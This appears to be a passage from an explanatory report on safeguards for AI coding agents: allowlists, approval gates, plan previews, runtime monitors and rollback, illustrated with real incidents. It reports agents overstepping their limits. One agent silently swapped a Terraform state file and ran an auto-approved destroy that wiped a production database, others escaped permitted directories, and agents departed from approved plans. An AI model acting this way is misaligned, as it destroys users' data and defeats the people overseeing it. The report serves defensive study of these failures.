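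These figures are upper bounds, and the 21 cases of unchecked authority are weaker evidence than they look. The category is partly defined by a missing gate or limit, so citing these cases as evidence that gates would have worked is circular. At most, they show that such steps cause real harm when nothing checks them.

The wrong-target incidents make a better case for ordinary safeguards, because they are defined without reference to any safeguard and most involve coding agents, whose mistakes tend to affect files and databases. In one exception, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet transferred $441,000. A spending cap would help in such a case, but separate databases wouldn't.

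The count is also uncertain because a model assigned 17 incidents a different cause when it relabelled them. The 44 incidents in the first two rows would fall to 27 if all 17 had been wrongly placed there, or rise to 61 if all 17 belonged there but had been placed elsewhere. Both extremes are unlikely, but "61 percent" is still much too precise a figure for the share that separation and gates cover.

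Rollback has to be counted separately because its usefulness depends on the type of harm and hardly at all on the cause. It can restore lost data but can't make a disclosed file secret again, so it could help with at most roughly the 32 data losses, or 44 percent of the 72. The 44 percent can't be added to the 61 percent because many of the data losses are presumably also wrong targets, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many.

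Recording a single cause per incident also hides how causes combine. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, report that 82 percent of documented failures of agents in production spread over several layers, such as the single agent, a group of agents, or the people who supervise them. They are arguing for a framework built on those layers, so the percentage may depend partly on how they defined them. But the PocketOS deletion fits the general point, since it required both a stray token and an agent that used it, and a safeguard against either could have prevented it.

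### Why the catalogues give no coverage rate

A safeguard's coverage is the share of mishaps that it prevents or repairs. An incident catalogue contains some of the mishaps that the safeguard failed to prevent or repair, but almost none of those it did.

Suppose that agents at companies with separate test and production databases issue 1,000 commands that would destroy customers' data without that separation. Of these, 990 run on a test copy, and ten get through because the agent found a stray token. Separation has then prevented 99 percent of the losses. If there were only 20 such commands and ten got through, separation would have prevented only half. If half of the victims go public, the catalogue contains five records in both cases.

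Developers have little reason to report an agent that wiped a test copy, because they can reload the copy and carry on. *The Agent Incident Registry* accepts near misses, but only five of its 92 non-adversarial failures ended without real harm. It warns that people seldom report controls that worked. Successful repairs sometimes get into a catalogue, as Lemkin's did, but users who restore a file in a minute probably don't tell anyone.

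Enkrypt AI's registry has fields for which safeguards were present when something went wrong, but the sources rarely contain this information. They don't give the outcome of any control in 390 of the 487 records, so Enkrypt AI leaves control outcomes out of its analysis. The field for the agent's tool access is "unknown" in all 487. The registry therefore can't show how often a company had no separation and how often an agent got past it, although the two problems need quite different remedies.

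The registry's harm figures are weak evidence for confirmation gates. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 8 percent of the records on approval-gated systems involve real harm, compared with 54 percent of those on fully autonomous systems. But only 25 records cover approval-gated systems. Two involve real harm, and the other 23 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone whatever the product. When the registry's makers recalculated the shares for the whole catalogue as if every group had the same mix of disclosure types, the difference almost disappeared. The adjusted shares were 41 percent for approval-gated systems and 45 percent for fully autonomous ones, though these are also unreliable because there are so few records.

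Al Hasan and Biswas found 100 cases in which an agent got around an access control. In one, the agent wrote a file path that led outside its permitted directory and edited a separate project. These cases prove that access controls can fail, but they don't show how often, because users don't open bug reports when a control works.

METR notes that no agent on its list effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents. That may well be true of the 44, but an agent that did erase its logs would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

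The catalogues also lack any count of total use, so they can't show whether agents became more dangerous between 2025 and 2026 or people used them more and reported more of what went wrong. The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that the risk of a catastrophe grows with an agent's autonomy. Bug fixing and system setup account for over 65 percent of their incidents, and they support their argument with the share of those cases that were severe, 65 percent for bug fixing and 68 percent for setup. These shares are only slightly higher than the 60 percent across all their incidents, and they concede that their data can't give a failure rate for any task.

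Comparisons between vendors are no safer. Of METR's 24 public cases, 21 come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its agents behave. Enkrypt AI gives a similar warning about its own registry, whose counts depend on who publishes. (The registry's makers work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

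Aviation has a similar problem. The registry's makers point to NASA's collection of voluntary safety reports, which NASA says can't be used to estimate how often such events happen overall.

Estimating what share of mishaps safeguards prevent would require a record of what agents attempted as well as what they broke. A vendor could probably count refused commands, declined approvals and restored snapshots in its own logs. But some refused commands would have done no harm, so not every refusal prevented a mishap.

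## Why a list of permitted commands does not fix their effects

A command allowlist is probably the easiest safeguard to set up for a coding agent, because it takes only a few lines in a settings file. It also relies the most on the text of a command, which is a weakness, as Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident shows. In it, a user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. According to the project's README, preview, testing and production all share one database. The test setup recreates the executives table in that database, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its fix deletes 1,206 live records.

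Wang and colleagues don't describe an allowlist in this replay. If the developer had used one that included `make test`, as many projects would, the command would have run without a prompt and deleted the records.

### How an allowlist decides

When the model in Claude Code requests a shell command, the harness compares the command's text with the user's rules before running it. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so a rule for `npm test *` covers `npm test` and every longer command that starts with those words.

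Users can add rules by answering prompts. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt with the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. The user can approve the command once, or approve it and choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`. The second choice saves a rule that normally applies to future sessions anywhere in the repository.

OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar system for Codex, the company's coding agent, as of May 2026. Each rule specifies the opening words of a command and whether to allow it, ask the user or forbid it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. An allowed command runs outside Codex's sandbox without a prompt. If the shared database were on another machine, a sandbox with no network access would keep the tests from reaching it, but a rule allowing `make test` would remove that protection.

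Both products also handle lines that contain several commands. Codex splits a simple line into its parts and applies the strictest result to the whole line, so permission for `git add` does not extend to a deletion later on the same line. If shell features make a line hard to split, Codex treats it as a single command, which an ordinary rule for `git add` won't match. Claude Code asks the user when it can't parse a line.

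The main reason to have an allowlist is that asking the user about every command doesn't work for long. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that approving each step is effective, but say it takes constant attention and removes most of the benefit of an agent. They expect most developers to eventually give in and allow everything. An allowlist lets the user skip approving familiar commands such as `git status` while still reviewing unfamiliar ones.

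An allowlist also works regardless of what is in the model's context, because the harness applies the rules. An instruction in a prompt only influences which actions the model attempts. During Lemkin's code freeze, a rule requiring approval for the agent's database commands would at least have shown him an approval request before they ran.

Some evidence suggests that such checks help. In Wang and colleagues' replays, agents caused harm in only 2 to 5 percent of sessions with tool-layer checks, though that category includes narrower credentials and spending caps as well as allowlists.

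*Denylists*, which name forbidden commands, give less protection than they appear to. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is written. Vyskočil and colleagues go further, arguing that lists of permitted commands and lists of forbidden ones both fail because nobody can write rules without loopholes. They rely on reports rather than measurements and are arguing for their own container, but Anthropic's warning about its own product gives their claim some support.

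None of this would have mattered for `make test`, which the agent ran in the ordinary way and for the ordinary reason.

### The same text in two environments

In the matched control for the Replit replay, the tests use a temporary database, so the same command, `make test`, erases no live records. A rule based only on the command's text must either allow it in both cases or block it in both.

The effect of `make test` depends on several files that the rule doesn't cover. `make` runs the commands listed under "test" in a project file. Those commands start the test setup, which connects to whichever database is specified in the project's settings. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow. This is a sensible precaution, but the prompt shows only commands, and the user would also need to know which database the tests will use.

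A saved rule can also outlast the facts that justified it. A developer might approve `make test` in March, when the tests use a temporary database, and a colleague might change the settings in June so that they use the shared one. The rule would still allow the command. The agent's own edits also change what the command does, because the tests run the code it edits.

Stricter patterns don't solve this. A rule that blocks any command containing the word "production" would let through `make test` and the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, because neither contains the word. Anthropic calls rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Claude Code's general syntax for matching a single argument works only in rules that block a call or require approval, because a call with one safe argument can still be unsafe.

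### The same name for a different object

Approval can also fail when a name stays the same but the thing it refers to changes. Commey (2026) argues in *Names Are Not Objects* that many attacks on coding agents have this one cause. A check approves a name, such as a file path, and a later step connects the name to a different object. Operating-system designers have known this problem for decades as the gap between the *time of check* and the *time of use*.

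Human approval has the same weakness. Someone may read the changes in a commit and approve it, but if the approval covers only the request to commit, it remains valid after the contents change. Commey also cites a case where six coding assistants showed the user the name of one file but wrote to a different one.

Wang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding a vulnerability reported in the code editor Cursor, in which a tool connected through MCP changes after the user has approved it. When they tied the approval to the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. They then tied it to a *hash* of the tool's description, a short string calculated from the text that in practice changes whenever the text does. When they checked the hash at every call, harm followed in 0 of 16 sessions.

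None of the 16 sessions was harmful, but by a standard calculation that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent. Still, there is a clear reason to expect zero harmful sessions. A changed description no longer matches the approved hash, so the approval lapses whether or not the model detects the change.

However, the hash covers only the tool's description. If a maintainer updates the program behind the tool and leaves the description alone, the approval still stands, even if the tool now has a different effect. The check also makes more work for users, who must approve the tool again after every legitimate change to its description.

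Claude Code's permission rules identify MCP tools by server and tool name. Claude Code might still pass the same test, because it may have other checks besides its permission rules.

### Permitted steps in a harmful order

Some harm comes from a sequence of steps that each look fine. Cloud storage services can save disk space by replacing a document with a placeholder, a small or empty file that has the document's name but not its contents. In an incident with Anthropic's Cowork, a user asked the agent to reorganise a folder of documents that Apple's iCloud had replaced in this way. The agent copied the placeholders to a new location, then deleted the originals.

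Copying a file does no harm, and deleting the original is a normal way to finish a move if the copy is good. Here the copies were empty. A rule that applies to each command separately can't block a deletion because the copy before it failed. Most people would probably require an agent to ask before deleting files, but a user who had just asked for a tidier folder would have little reason to refuse.

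An assistant may need to read customer records and send mail, so its owner permits both. Whether a message discloses anything often depends on what the assistant read before writing it.

### What Rice's theorem and Schneider's result rule out

One possible fix is a checker that works out what a command will do before running it. It would read the project's `make` file, the test setup and every program they call, and refuse the command if any of them would delete production data. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits how well this can work.

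The theorem is about *semantic properties*, which are properties of what a program does. "Deletes the executives table" is a semantic property, while "contains the word `delete`" is a property of the program's text. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program will delete the executives table. Take any program that leaves the table alone, and add a last line that deletes it. The new program deletes the table only if the original part finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the original program finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can always do that, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

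An imperfect checker is still possible. It can refuse whenever it is unsure, which means refusing some harmless programs, and still be right about most programs that people actually write. Rice's theorem was also not the obstacle in the shared-database example, because anyone who read the README and the test setup would have known the database was shared and could have predicted the deletion. The allowlist would have failed because it checked only for two words.

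Another possible repair is to monitor the program while it runs and stop it just before a forbidden action. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised precisely which policies such a monitor can enforce. According to the lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the monitor must gain control at every event that matters to the policy, block any event that would break the policy, and be safe from tampering.

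According to Schneider, such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. Basin et al. (2012) summarise this as meaning that a run's sequence of actions is enough to decide whether it complies, and that in a run that complies, nothing bad has happened at any earlier point. Every violation therefore happens at a definite moment, so there is a last chance to stop it.

"The agent never deletes the executives table" is a safety property. "The agent eventually restores everything it deletes" is not a safety property, because the agent could always restore the data later, so a monitor never reaches a point where the rule is definitely broken. "The agent's messages reveal nothing about the customer records" is not one either, because checking it requires comparing the run with others in which the records were different. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies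 that are not safety properties.

Schneider's result is more encouraging about harmful sequences than one might expect. Basin et al. count access rules that depend on earlier actions among the enforceable ones. "Do not delete a document until a copy with its real contents exists" is such a rule, and a monitor could enforce it if it kept a record of earlier calls and could inspect the files. A plain list of patterns keeps no such record. (The wording matters. A rule that the copy must match the original would have passed in the Cowork case, because both were placeholders.)

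The conditions also explain why the position of a check matters. In the test example, a monitor at the command line receives only the command `make test`, while a monitor at the database receives the request to remove the table. Only the database monitor can stop the deletion and still let harmless test runs through. A monitor also can't block actions that it can only observe, such as the searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers.

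Neither result rules out a narrow list of tools with fixed effects. Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must work for every program, but a developer with ten small tools only has to understand those ten. A tool that only looks up a booking by its number can't delete a table, whatever the model writes in the request. Some ordinary commands come close to having fixed effects, such as `wc`, which counts the words in a file. Claude Code runs a built-in set of such read-only commands without asking the user for permission.

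*Interpreters*, programs that run whatever code they receive, are at the other extreme. Commey points out that no check on an interpreter's arguments can make it safe. `make test` belongs with the interpreters, even though it looks like a fixed command, because it runs whatever commands the project lists under "test".

### Checking at the resource, and what it costs

The natural response is to put the check where the effect happens. For example, a database can give each program a *role*, an account with its own list of rights, and enforce those rights no matter which command or script sends the request. If the tests connect under a role that can read the executives table but not delete or replace it, `make test` stops with an error and the 1,206 records remain intact.

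The agent still can't test its fix until somebody gives the tests their own database, and the restricted role is then only a backup safeguard. The role also gives no protection if the agent can find a password with broader permissions elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did with a token.

A *typed tool* replaces free-form commands with one operation and a few arguments of fixed kinds. A shop might give its agent a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount of up to 50 euros. The agent can't use it to empty the account, but it can still refund the wrong order. It also can't do anything that nobody has written a tool for, which would severely limit a coding agent whose tasks vary from day to day.

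Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, goes further and ties access to specific objects. The agent cannot open files or connections itself and must send each request to a separate program, the broker. The broker works out which file, program or address the request refers to and applies the policy to that object. If the policy requires approval, a person sees the object and not just the name the agent used. The broker then checks that it is still acting on the object it authorised. An approval works once, for one agent and one request, and expires after ten minutes, or sooner if the object changes.

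Commey compared a prototype with a plain allowlist and with an allowlist plus a command sandbox modelled on those in current products.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Single operations completed (of 46) | Whole workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| Commey's object-bound design | 2, with 14 more held for a person's review | 43 | 4 |

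The figure of 66 out of 74 does not estimate how often allowlists fail in practice. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, and many of the attacks exploit the gap between names and objects that the design is meant to close. The test also assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, whereas most of Wang and colleagues' real-world cases had no attacker. Comparing the rows is more useful, because every setup faced the same attacks.

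The two successful attacks sent secret data to an address that the agent was allowed to contact. Schneider's result would lead one to expect this, since a monitor cannot determine from a single run what a message reveals. Commey suggests tracking where data came from, or making sure that no agent has both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

Binding access to objects is also hard to get right. Commey found eight flaws in the prototype while building it, and seven came from confusing a name with an object. In one early version, an approval remained valid after the file behind the approved name had changed.

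The prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven workflows, because a workflow fails as soon as one of its steps does. Of the three that failed, one needed to start other programs, one needed to set up a separate Python environment, and one used a git command that commits every edited file at once. Programmers do all of these things routinely. The delay, about 4 milliseconds for a request that does no other work, hardly matters compared with the blocked work.

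`make test` probably wouldn't run under Commey's rules, because `make` works by starting other programs, and the prototype doesn't let the programs it launches do that. The prototype also blocks their network access, so tests that need a database on another machine would fail even without `make`. The live records would be safe, but as with the restricted role, someone would have to change the project before the agent could test its fix.

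Narrower checks may interfere less with an agent's work. In Wang and colleagues' replays, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task in 57 of 120 sessions (48%) with tool-layer checks and in 94 of 234 sessions (40%) with no defence. The two groups contain different replays, so the higher completion rate doesn't mean that checks help an agent finish its work. But it suggests that a check on one risky operation, unlike a ban on starting other programs, can leave most of the task unaffected.

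## When the run departs from the previewed plan

Checks on individual operations take work to set up, because someone has to decide in advance what each operation may do. A preview takes less work, because someone only has to look at what is about to happen and approve or reject it. But that decision is only useful if the run then does what the preview showed, which depends a lot on what produced the preview.

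### A computed plan and a described one

HashiCorp's Terraform is a widely used tool for managing cloud infrastructure. Engineers describe the servers, networks and databases they want in text files. Terraform compares this description with its *state file*, a record of the real objects it manages, and works out the changes needed. A guide on Mintlify shows the resulting list, which marks each object to create with a plus sign and each one to destroy with a minus sign, and gives a total for each kind of change.

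An engineer can save this plan to a file and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform then performs the operations in the file, and the engineer cannot add options that would change them. It also rejects the plan as stale if the state file has changed since the plan was made.

That check covers Terraform's own record, not the real infrastructure. Documentation for an older version, hosted on go-mod-viewer, describes it as an advantage that a saved plan runs even if the infrastructure has since changed. If a colleague changes a server by hand through the cloud provider's website, the state file stays the same, so the plan still passes the check.

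A coding agent's plan mode gives a much weaker guarantee. The user approves a description in words. That description stays in the model's context, but the model still chooses each tool call as it goes. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan "only advisory" because nothing enforces it. A step like "remove the duplicate servers" could be carried out with many commands, and approving it doesn't settle which one the agent will run. The same is true of Replit's planning-only mode once the user leaves it.

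A run can go wrong even if its preview looked fine. Conditions may have changed since the preview, the preview may have relied on wrong assumptions, or the agent may have revised its steps after new output or an error. A deletion in February 2026 involved all three.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club offers online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

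On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to build everything from scratch. He let the agent run the plan and apply it, then noticed a long list of new resources and asked why there were so many. He cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

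Grigorev then told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and, without his noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one. Then it reported that it could not finish the job as planned and would run `terraform destroy` instead. It argued that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop the agent.

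`terraform destroy` removes every object that the state file lists for the current setup. The older file listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's network, load balancers and servers, the database that held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots.

Terraform's destroy command normally prints a plan of what it will delete and waits for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve command", which means the agent used the option that skips confirmation. Nobody read a list of what would be deleted. Grigorev did read the agent's reason for the command, which was sensible in general but wrong about this state file.

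He might well have caught the mistake if Terraform had paused for confirmation, since he had spotted a suspiciously long list about an hour earlier. But he could still have missed it, because the duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals and many entries would probably have had the names he expected.

Fortune (2026) says the root cause was a setup mistake on a new laptop that left the automation without an accurate record of what existed. That explains the duplicates but not the deletion. By the time the agent ran the destroy command, Terraform had an accurate record of production, so the command reached production. If the laptop's incomplete file had still been in place, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

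Wang and colleagues label the case a wrong target, which fits the last step, but each earlier step offered a different chance to prevent the deletion. Terraform had the wrong information because a file was missing, the swap changed the record between Grigorev's instruction and the deletion, and an obstacle led the agent to change its method. If someone had saved a plan before the swap, Terraform would have rejected it as stale. A plan saved after the swap would have listed the production database for deletion, and applying it would have deleted the database.

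AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He has since moved the state file to shared online storage, so that every computer uses the same record, and turned on deletion protection both in Terraform and in AWS. He admits someone could still switch the protection off with a command. The agent no longer runs Terraform, and Grigorev reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

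### When the world changes between check and use

Commey's attacks exploit the gap between time of check and time of use by swapping an object behind an approved name. This gap also causes problems when nobody is attacking. An agent reads something, the model takes a few seconds to choose an action, and by then the information may be out of date.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied this in agents that operate a web browser. They built nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule while the model is working. In one, the user wants a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500, the price refreshes to $700, and the button the agent is about to press still looks the same. On other pages, a subscription pop-up covers the link or a one-time login code expires.

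In tests on these pages and on five real websites, each of ten open-source agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that select a button through the page's code often coped with moving layouts, because a click on a button that has gone usually fails instead of hitting something else. Agents that click at screen coordinates did worse. Selecting the right button did not help when its price had changed. The tests show that the weakness is common, but not how often it costs anyone money, because the pages are designed to change at just the wrong moment.

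In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 existing test tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, each needing at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 were vulnerable, meaning that a later call relies on something an earlier call read and that could have changed since. They then tried three remedies using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor found only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The most convincing remedy was to fuse two calls into one operation so that the model doesn't run between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

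With all three remedies in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerable sequence fell from 12 to 8 percent, or by about three runs in 66. The initial 12 percent is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the runs the monitor caught, since 14 percent of 55 is about eight runs, or 12 percent of 66. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs, and the improvement means little.

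There isn't much other evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, found only two papers on this fault in agents, and its descriptions match these two.

When someone approves a whole plan, minutes or hours can pass before the last step runs, a longer gap than after approving a single click. *Approved Too Late* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly an approval can go out of date, although it deals with systems that adjust their own settings as they run. In five simulated environments, it compared the verdict on a proposed change with the verdict on the same change after a fixed delay. Between 5.3 and 48.4 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the environment, so an expiry time that suits one system could be far too long for another.

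### How often agents leave their own plans

An agent can also depart from a plan when nothing around it has changed. If a plan has 20 steps and the agent has an independent 2 percent chance of departing from it at each step, the chance that all 20 go as planned is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. About 33 percent of runs would therefore include at least one departure.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If an agent misreads a configuration file at step three, steps four to ten may all be wrong for the same reason. When departures cluster like this, fewer runs contain any. The share of runs affected could be as low as 2 percent, if each run departs at every step or at none, or as high as 40 percent, if no run departs more than once. The per-step rate is also unlikely to stay at 2 percent, because error messages and file contents accumulate in the model's context during the run.

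Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents depart from their plans. They had three language models each write a plan for a task, then put the plan in the model's context and let it choose its actions one at a time, much as a plan mode does. A program checked whether the run contained the planned steps in the right order. In a separate setup, the surrounding software made the model follow a fixed plan without revising it. The ranges below cover the three models.

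| Test tasks | Runs that kept the plan when it was only advice | Tasks solved with the plan as advice | Tasks solved with a fixed, enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (chores in a simulated home) | 22–27% | 15–54% | 52–56% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | about 4% | 4–15% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12–25% | 13–36% | 25–37% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% | 30–47% | 29–37% |

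Oota and colleagues summarise the first three rows as 22 to 45 percent, but their detailed results go as low as 12 percent, for Google's Gemma 4 on software bugs.

These measurements are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program's agreement with them was about the same. The program also allows extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent that did everything on its list but deleted a database halfway through would count as having kept its plan. An agent that skipped a harmless check would count as having departed from it. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many runs did something dangerous.

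The results allow a rough test of the assumption that every step carries the same risk. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 kept 37 percent of plans with four or five steps. Under that assumption, it should have kept about 24 percent of plans with six or seven steps, and it kept 21 percent. Gemma 4 kept 50 percent of the shorter plans, so it should have kept 36 percent of the longer ones, but it kept only 5 percent. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks. Either way, multiplying a single error rate by the number of steps can give a badly wrong estimate.

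Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and offer some explanations for why agents depart from their plans. Each run used one of four models from 2025 or earlier. The agent's standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix, though the researchers changed or removed this plan in many runs. Some models skipped the reproduction step, apparently because their training had taught them a different routine. The researchers also suspected that the plan has less influence as a run gets longer, so they tried repeating it every five steps. All four models then solved more bugs, although only one followed the plan noticeably better.

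A reminder like this is easy to add and seems worthwhile, but it only makes a departure less likely. It wouldn't have prevented the DataTalks.Club deletion, where the agent appears to have been pursuing the right goal when it chose a different way to reach it.

### Holding the run to the plan

The strictest remedy is to run the saved plan and nothing else. This suits Terraform because its plan consists of exact operations. But HashiCorp explains that Terraform treats being passed a saved plan as approval and applies it without prompting for confirmation. An agent with permission to save and apply plans could do both within seconds, before anyone had read the plan. Permission to apply has to stay with a person, as in Grigorev's new arrangement, or with a system that applies only plans a person has approved.

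Another remedy is to check again just before each write. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system in which each approval covers the objects to be changed, the permitted changes and the facts that must stay the same. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks that vendor, the approval lapses. Each approval also works only once, so a retry can't pay the same invoice twice.

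Jiang and colleagues do something similar in the browser. If the page changes while the model is choosing its next action, their software cancels the action and alerts the user. This shrinks the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but doesn't close it. The software could also be tiresome on a news site whose advertisements keep reloading, since it doesn't check whether a change matters to the task.

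Checking again before applying a plan doesn't correct wrong information the plan was based on. If the state file is missing both when the engineer makes the plan and when Terraform applies it, nothing has changed in between and the check passes.

The remaining option is to stop the run whenever the agent departs from the plan. This would very likely have worked at DataTalks.Club, because the agent announced that it was abandoning the approach Grigorev had asked for. A program could have detected that `terraform destroy` was not one of the commands for deleting individual resources. Vaguer plans are harder to enforce. If people can barely agree on whether a run followed its plan, software will probably both raise false alarms and miss real departures.

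Liu and colleagues tested four models on 497 bugs, and all four solved fewer bugs overall without a plan than with one. But holding an agent to a fixed plan can limit its ability to respond to what it finds, which is why people use agents instead of scripts. Depending on the model, the agent fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without the plan that it had failed to fix with it. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had required a test that reproduces the bug, and the agent had written a faulty test and spent the run trying to satisfy it. Much of this was luck, since only 4 to 16 of the bugs per model kept the same pattern when the researchers repeated the runs.

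The table above suggests that rigid plans hurt performance less than one might expect. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and test, agents solved more tasks when the plan was enforced than when it was given as advice. They solved the same number in one and fewer in two. Both declines were on WebArena, where the share of tasks DeepSeek-V4 solved dropped from 47 to 37 percent. The enforced steps still appear to be descriptions that the model turns into actions, so this kind of enforcement is much looser than applying a saved Terraform plan. The two arrangements may also have used different plans for the same task.

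Allowing revisions between steps also gave mixed results, beating the fixed plan in seven of the 12 combinations. One of the largest improvements Oota and colleagues report, from 48 to 92 percent for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, came from carrying out several candidate plans and keeping the best result. That works in a simulated home, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a production database.

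A team can keep most of the flexibility by applying the strict rules only to writes that reach production. The agent could then read, experiment and change course freely on a test copy, and would need a new approved plan only when the old one no longer fits. For Grigorev, that would have meant reading one more list before the deletion. Someone fixing a fault in production itself might have to approve a new plan every few minutes, because every result can change the next step, and would probably read the tenth plan less carefully than the first.

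## What rollback restores and what it cannot

Rollback happens after the damage, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer still reading carefully by the tenth plan. It works whatever the cause and requires only that someone kept a copy. The other safeguards require someone to predict which commands are dangerous, which credentials are too broad or which steps need approval.

Data loss, which a copy can repair, is also the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. Al Hasan and Biswas found it in 170 of their 547 bug reports. PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit's customer all got their deleted databases back, two of them from copies they didn't know their hosting company had. That is a good record, but a hosting company may try harder to recover data for a customer whose story is in the news.

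### How a system returns to an earlier state

The simplest rollback method is a log of edits. OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), records every file that its own tools create, change or delete, and a single command reverses those changes. The log misses changes made by shell commands such as `npm install`, which can rewrite a project's `package-lock.json`. OpenDev therefore also keeps a hidden git repository and saves the project there at each step that modifies files.

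A snapshot captures the state of a whole disk or folder at one moment. Copying everything would be slow, so many file systems use *copy-on-write*. The snapshot records only which disk blocks belong to which file. When a program later changes a block, the file system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one. To restore the snapshot, the file system points the files back to the old blocks.

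Running programs also hold data in memory, which a file snapshot misses. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves both files and memory. The software freezes the agent's sandbox between two tool calls, saves the memory that has changed since the last save, takes a snapshot of the files and lets the sandbox continue.

Busy databases change too often for occasional snapshots to be enough. *Point-in-time restore* combines a regular full copy with a log of every change since. Suppose the last full copy is from midnight and an agent deletes a table at 14:32. An administrator can load the midnight copy and replay the log up to 14:31. The restored database will include orders placed up to 14:31 but none placed later.

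A *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The program opens the transaction, makes its changes, and then either *commits* them, which makes them permanent, or discards them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a database tool that commits each update before it replies to the agent. When they then issued the database's `ROLLBACK` command, there was no open transaction to reverse.

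### Compensating actions

A task that involves several companies can't be a single transaction, because no airline will lock its records while an agent looks for a hotel. "Sagas" (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, addressed a similar problem within databases. It proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones that commit separately, with compensating transactions to offset their effects. If T1, T2 and T3 have succeeded and T4 fails, the system runs the compensating transactions C3, C2 and C1. It works backwards because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If an agent created a customer and then an order for that customer, it has to delete the order first when undoing its work.

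Guo and colleagues use this method for databases. Their software saves the old values before a statement changes any rows, and afterwards it records which rows are new. To undo the statement, it puts the old values back and deletes the new rows. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM instead has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work. The repair then depends on the same kind of model that made the mistake.

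Compensating actions often leave some effects of the original action in place. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday and emails a confirmation. The agent can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the email. Cancelling also doesn't help a guest the hotel turned away in the meantime. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends sorting actions in advance by whether they can be offset, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't.

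### Four conditions for a complete repair

Restoring a snapshot repairs a mishap completely only if four conditions hold:

- The damaged state lies inside the snapshot.
- The agent could not alter or delete the snapshot.
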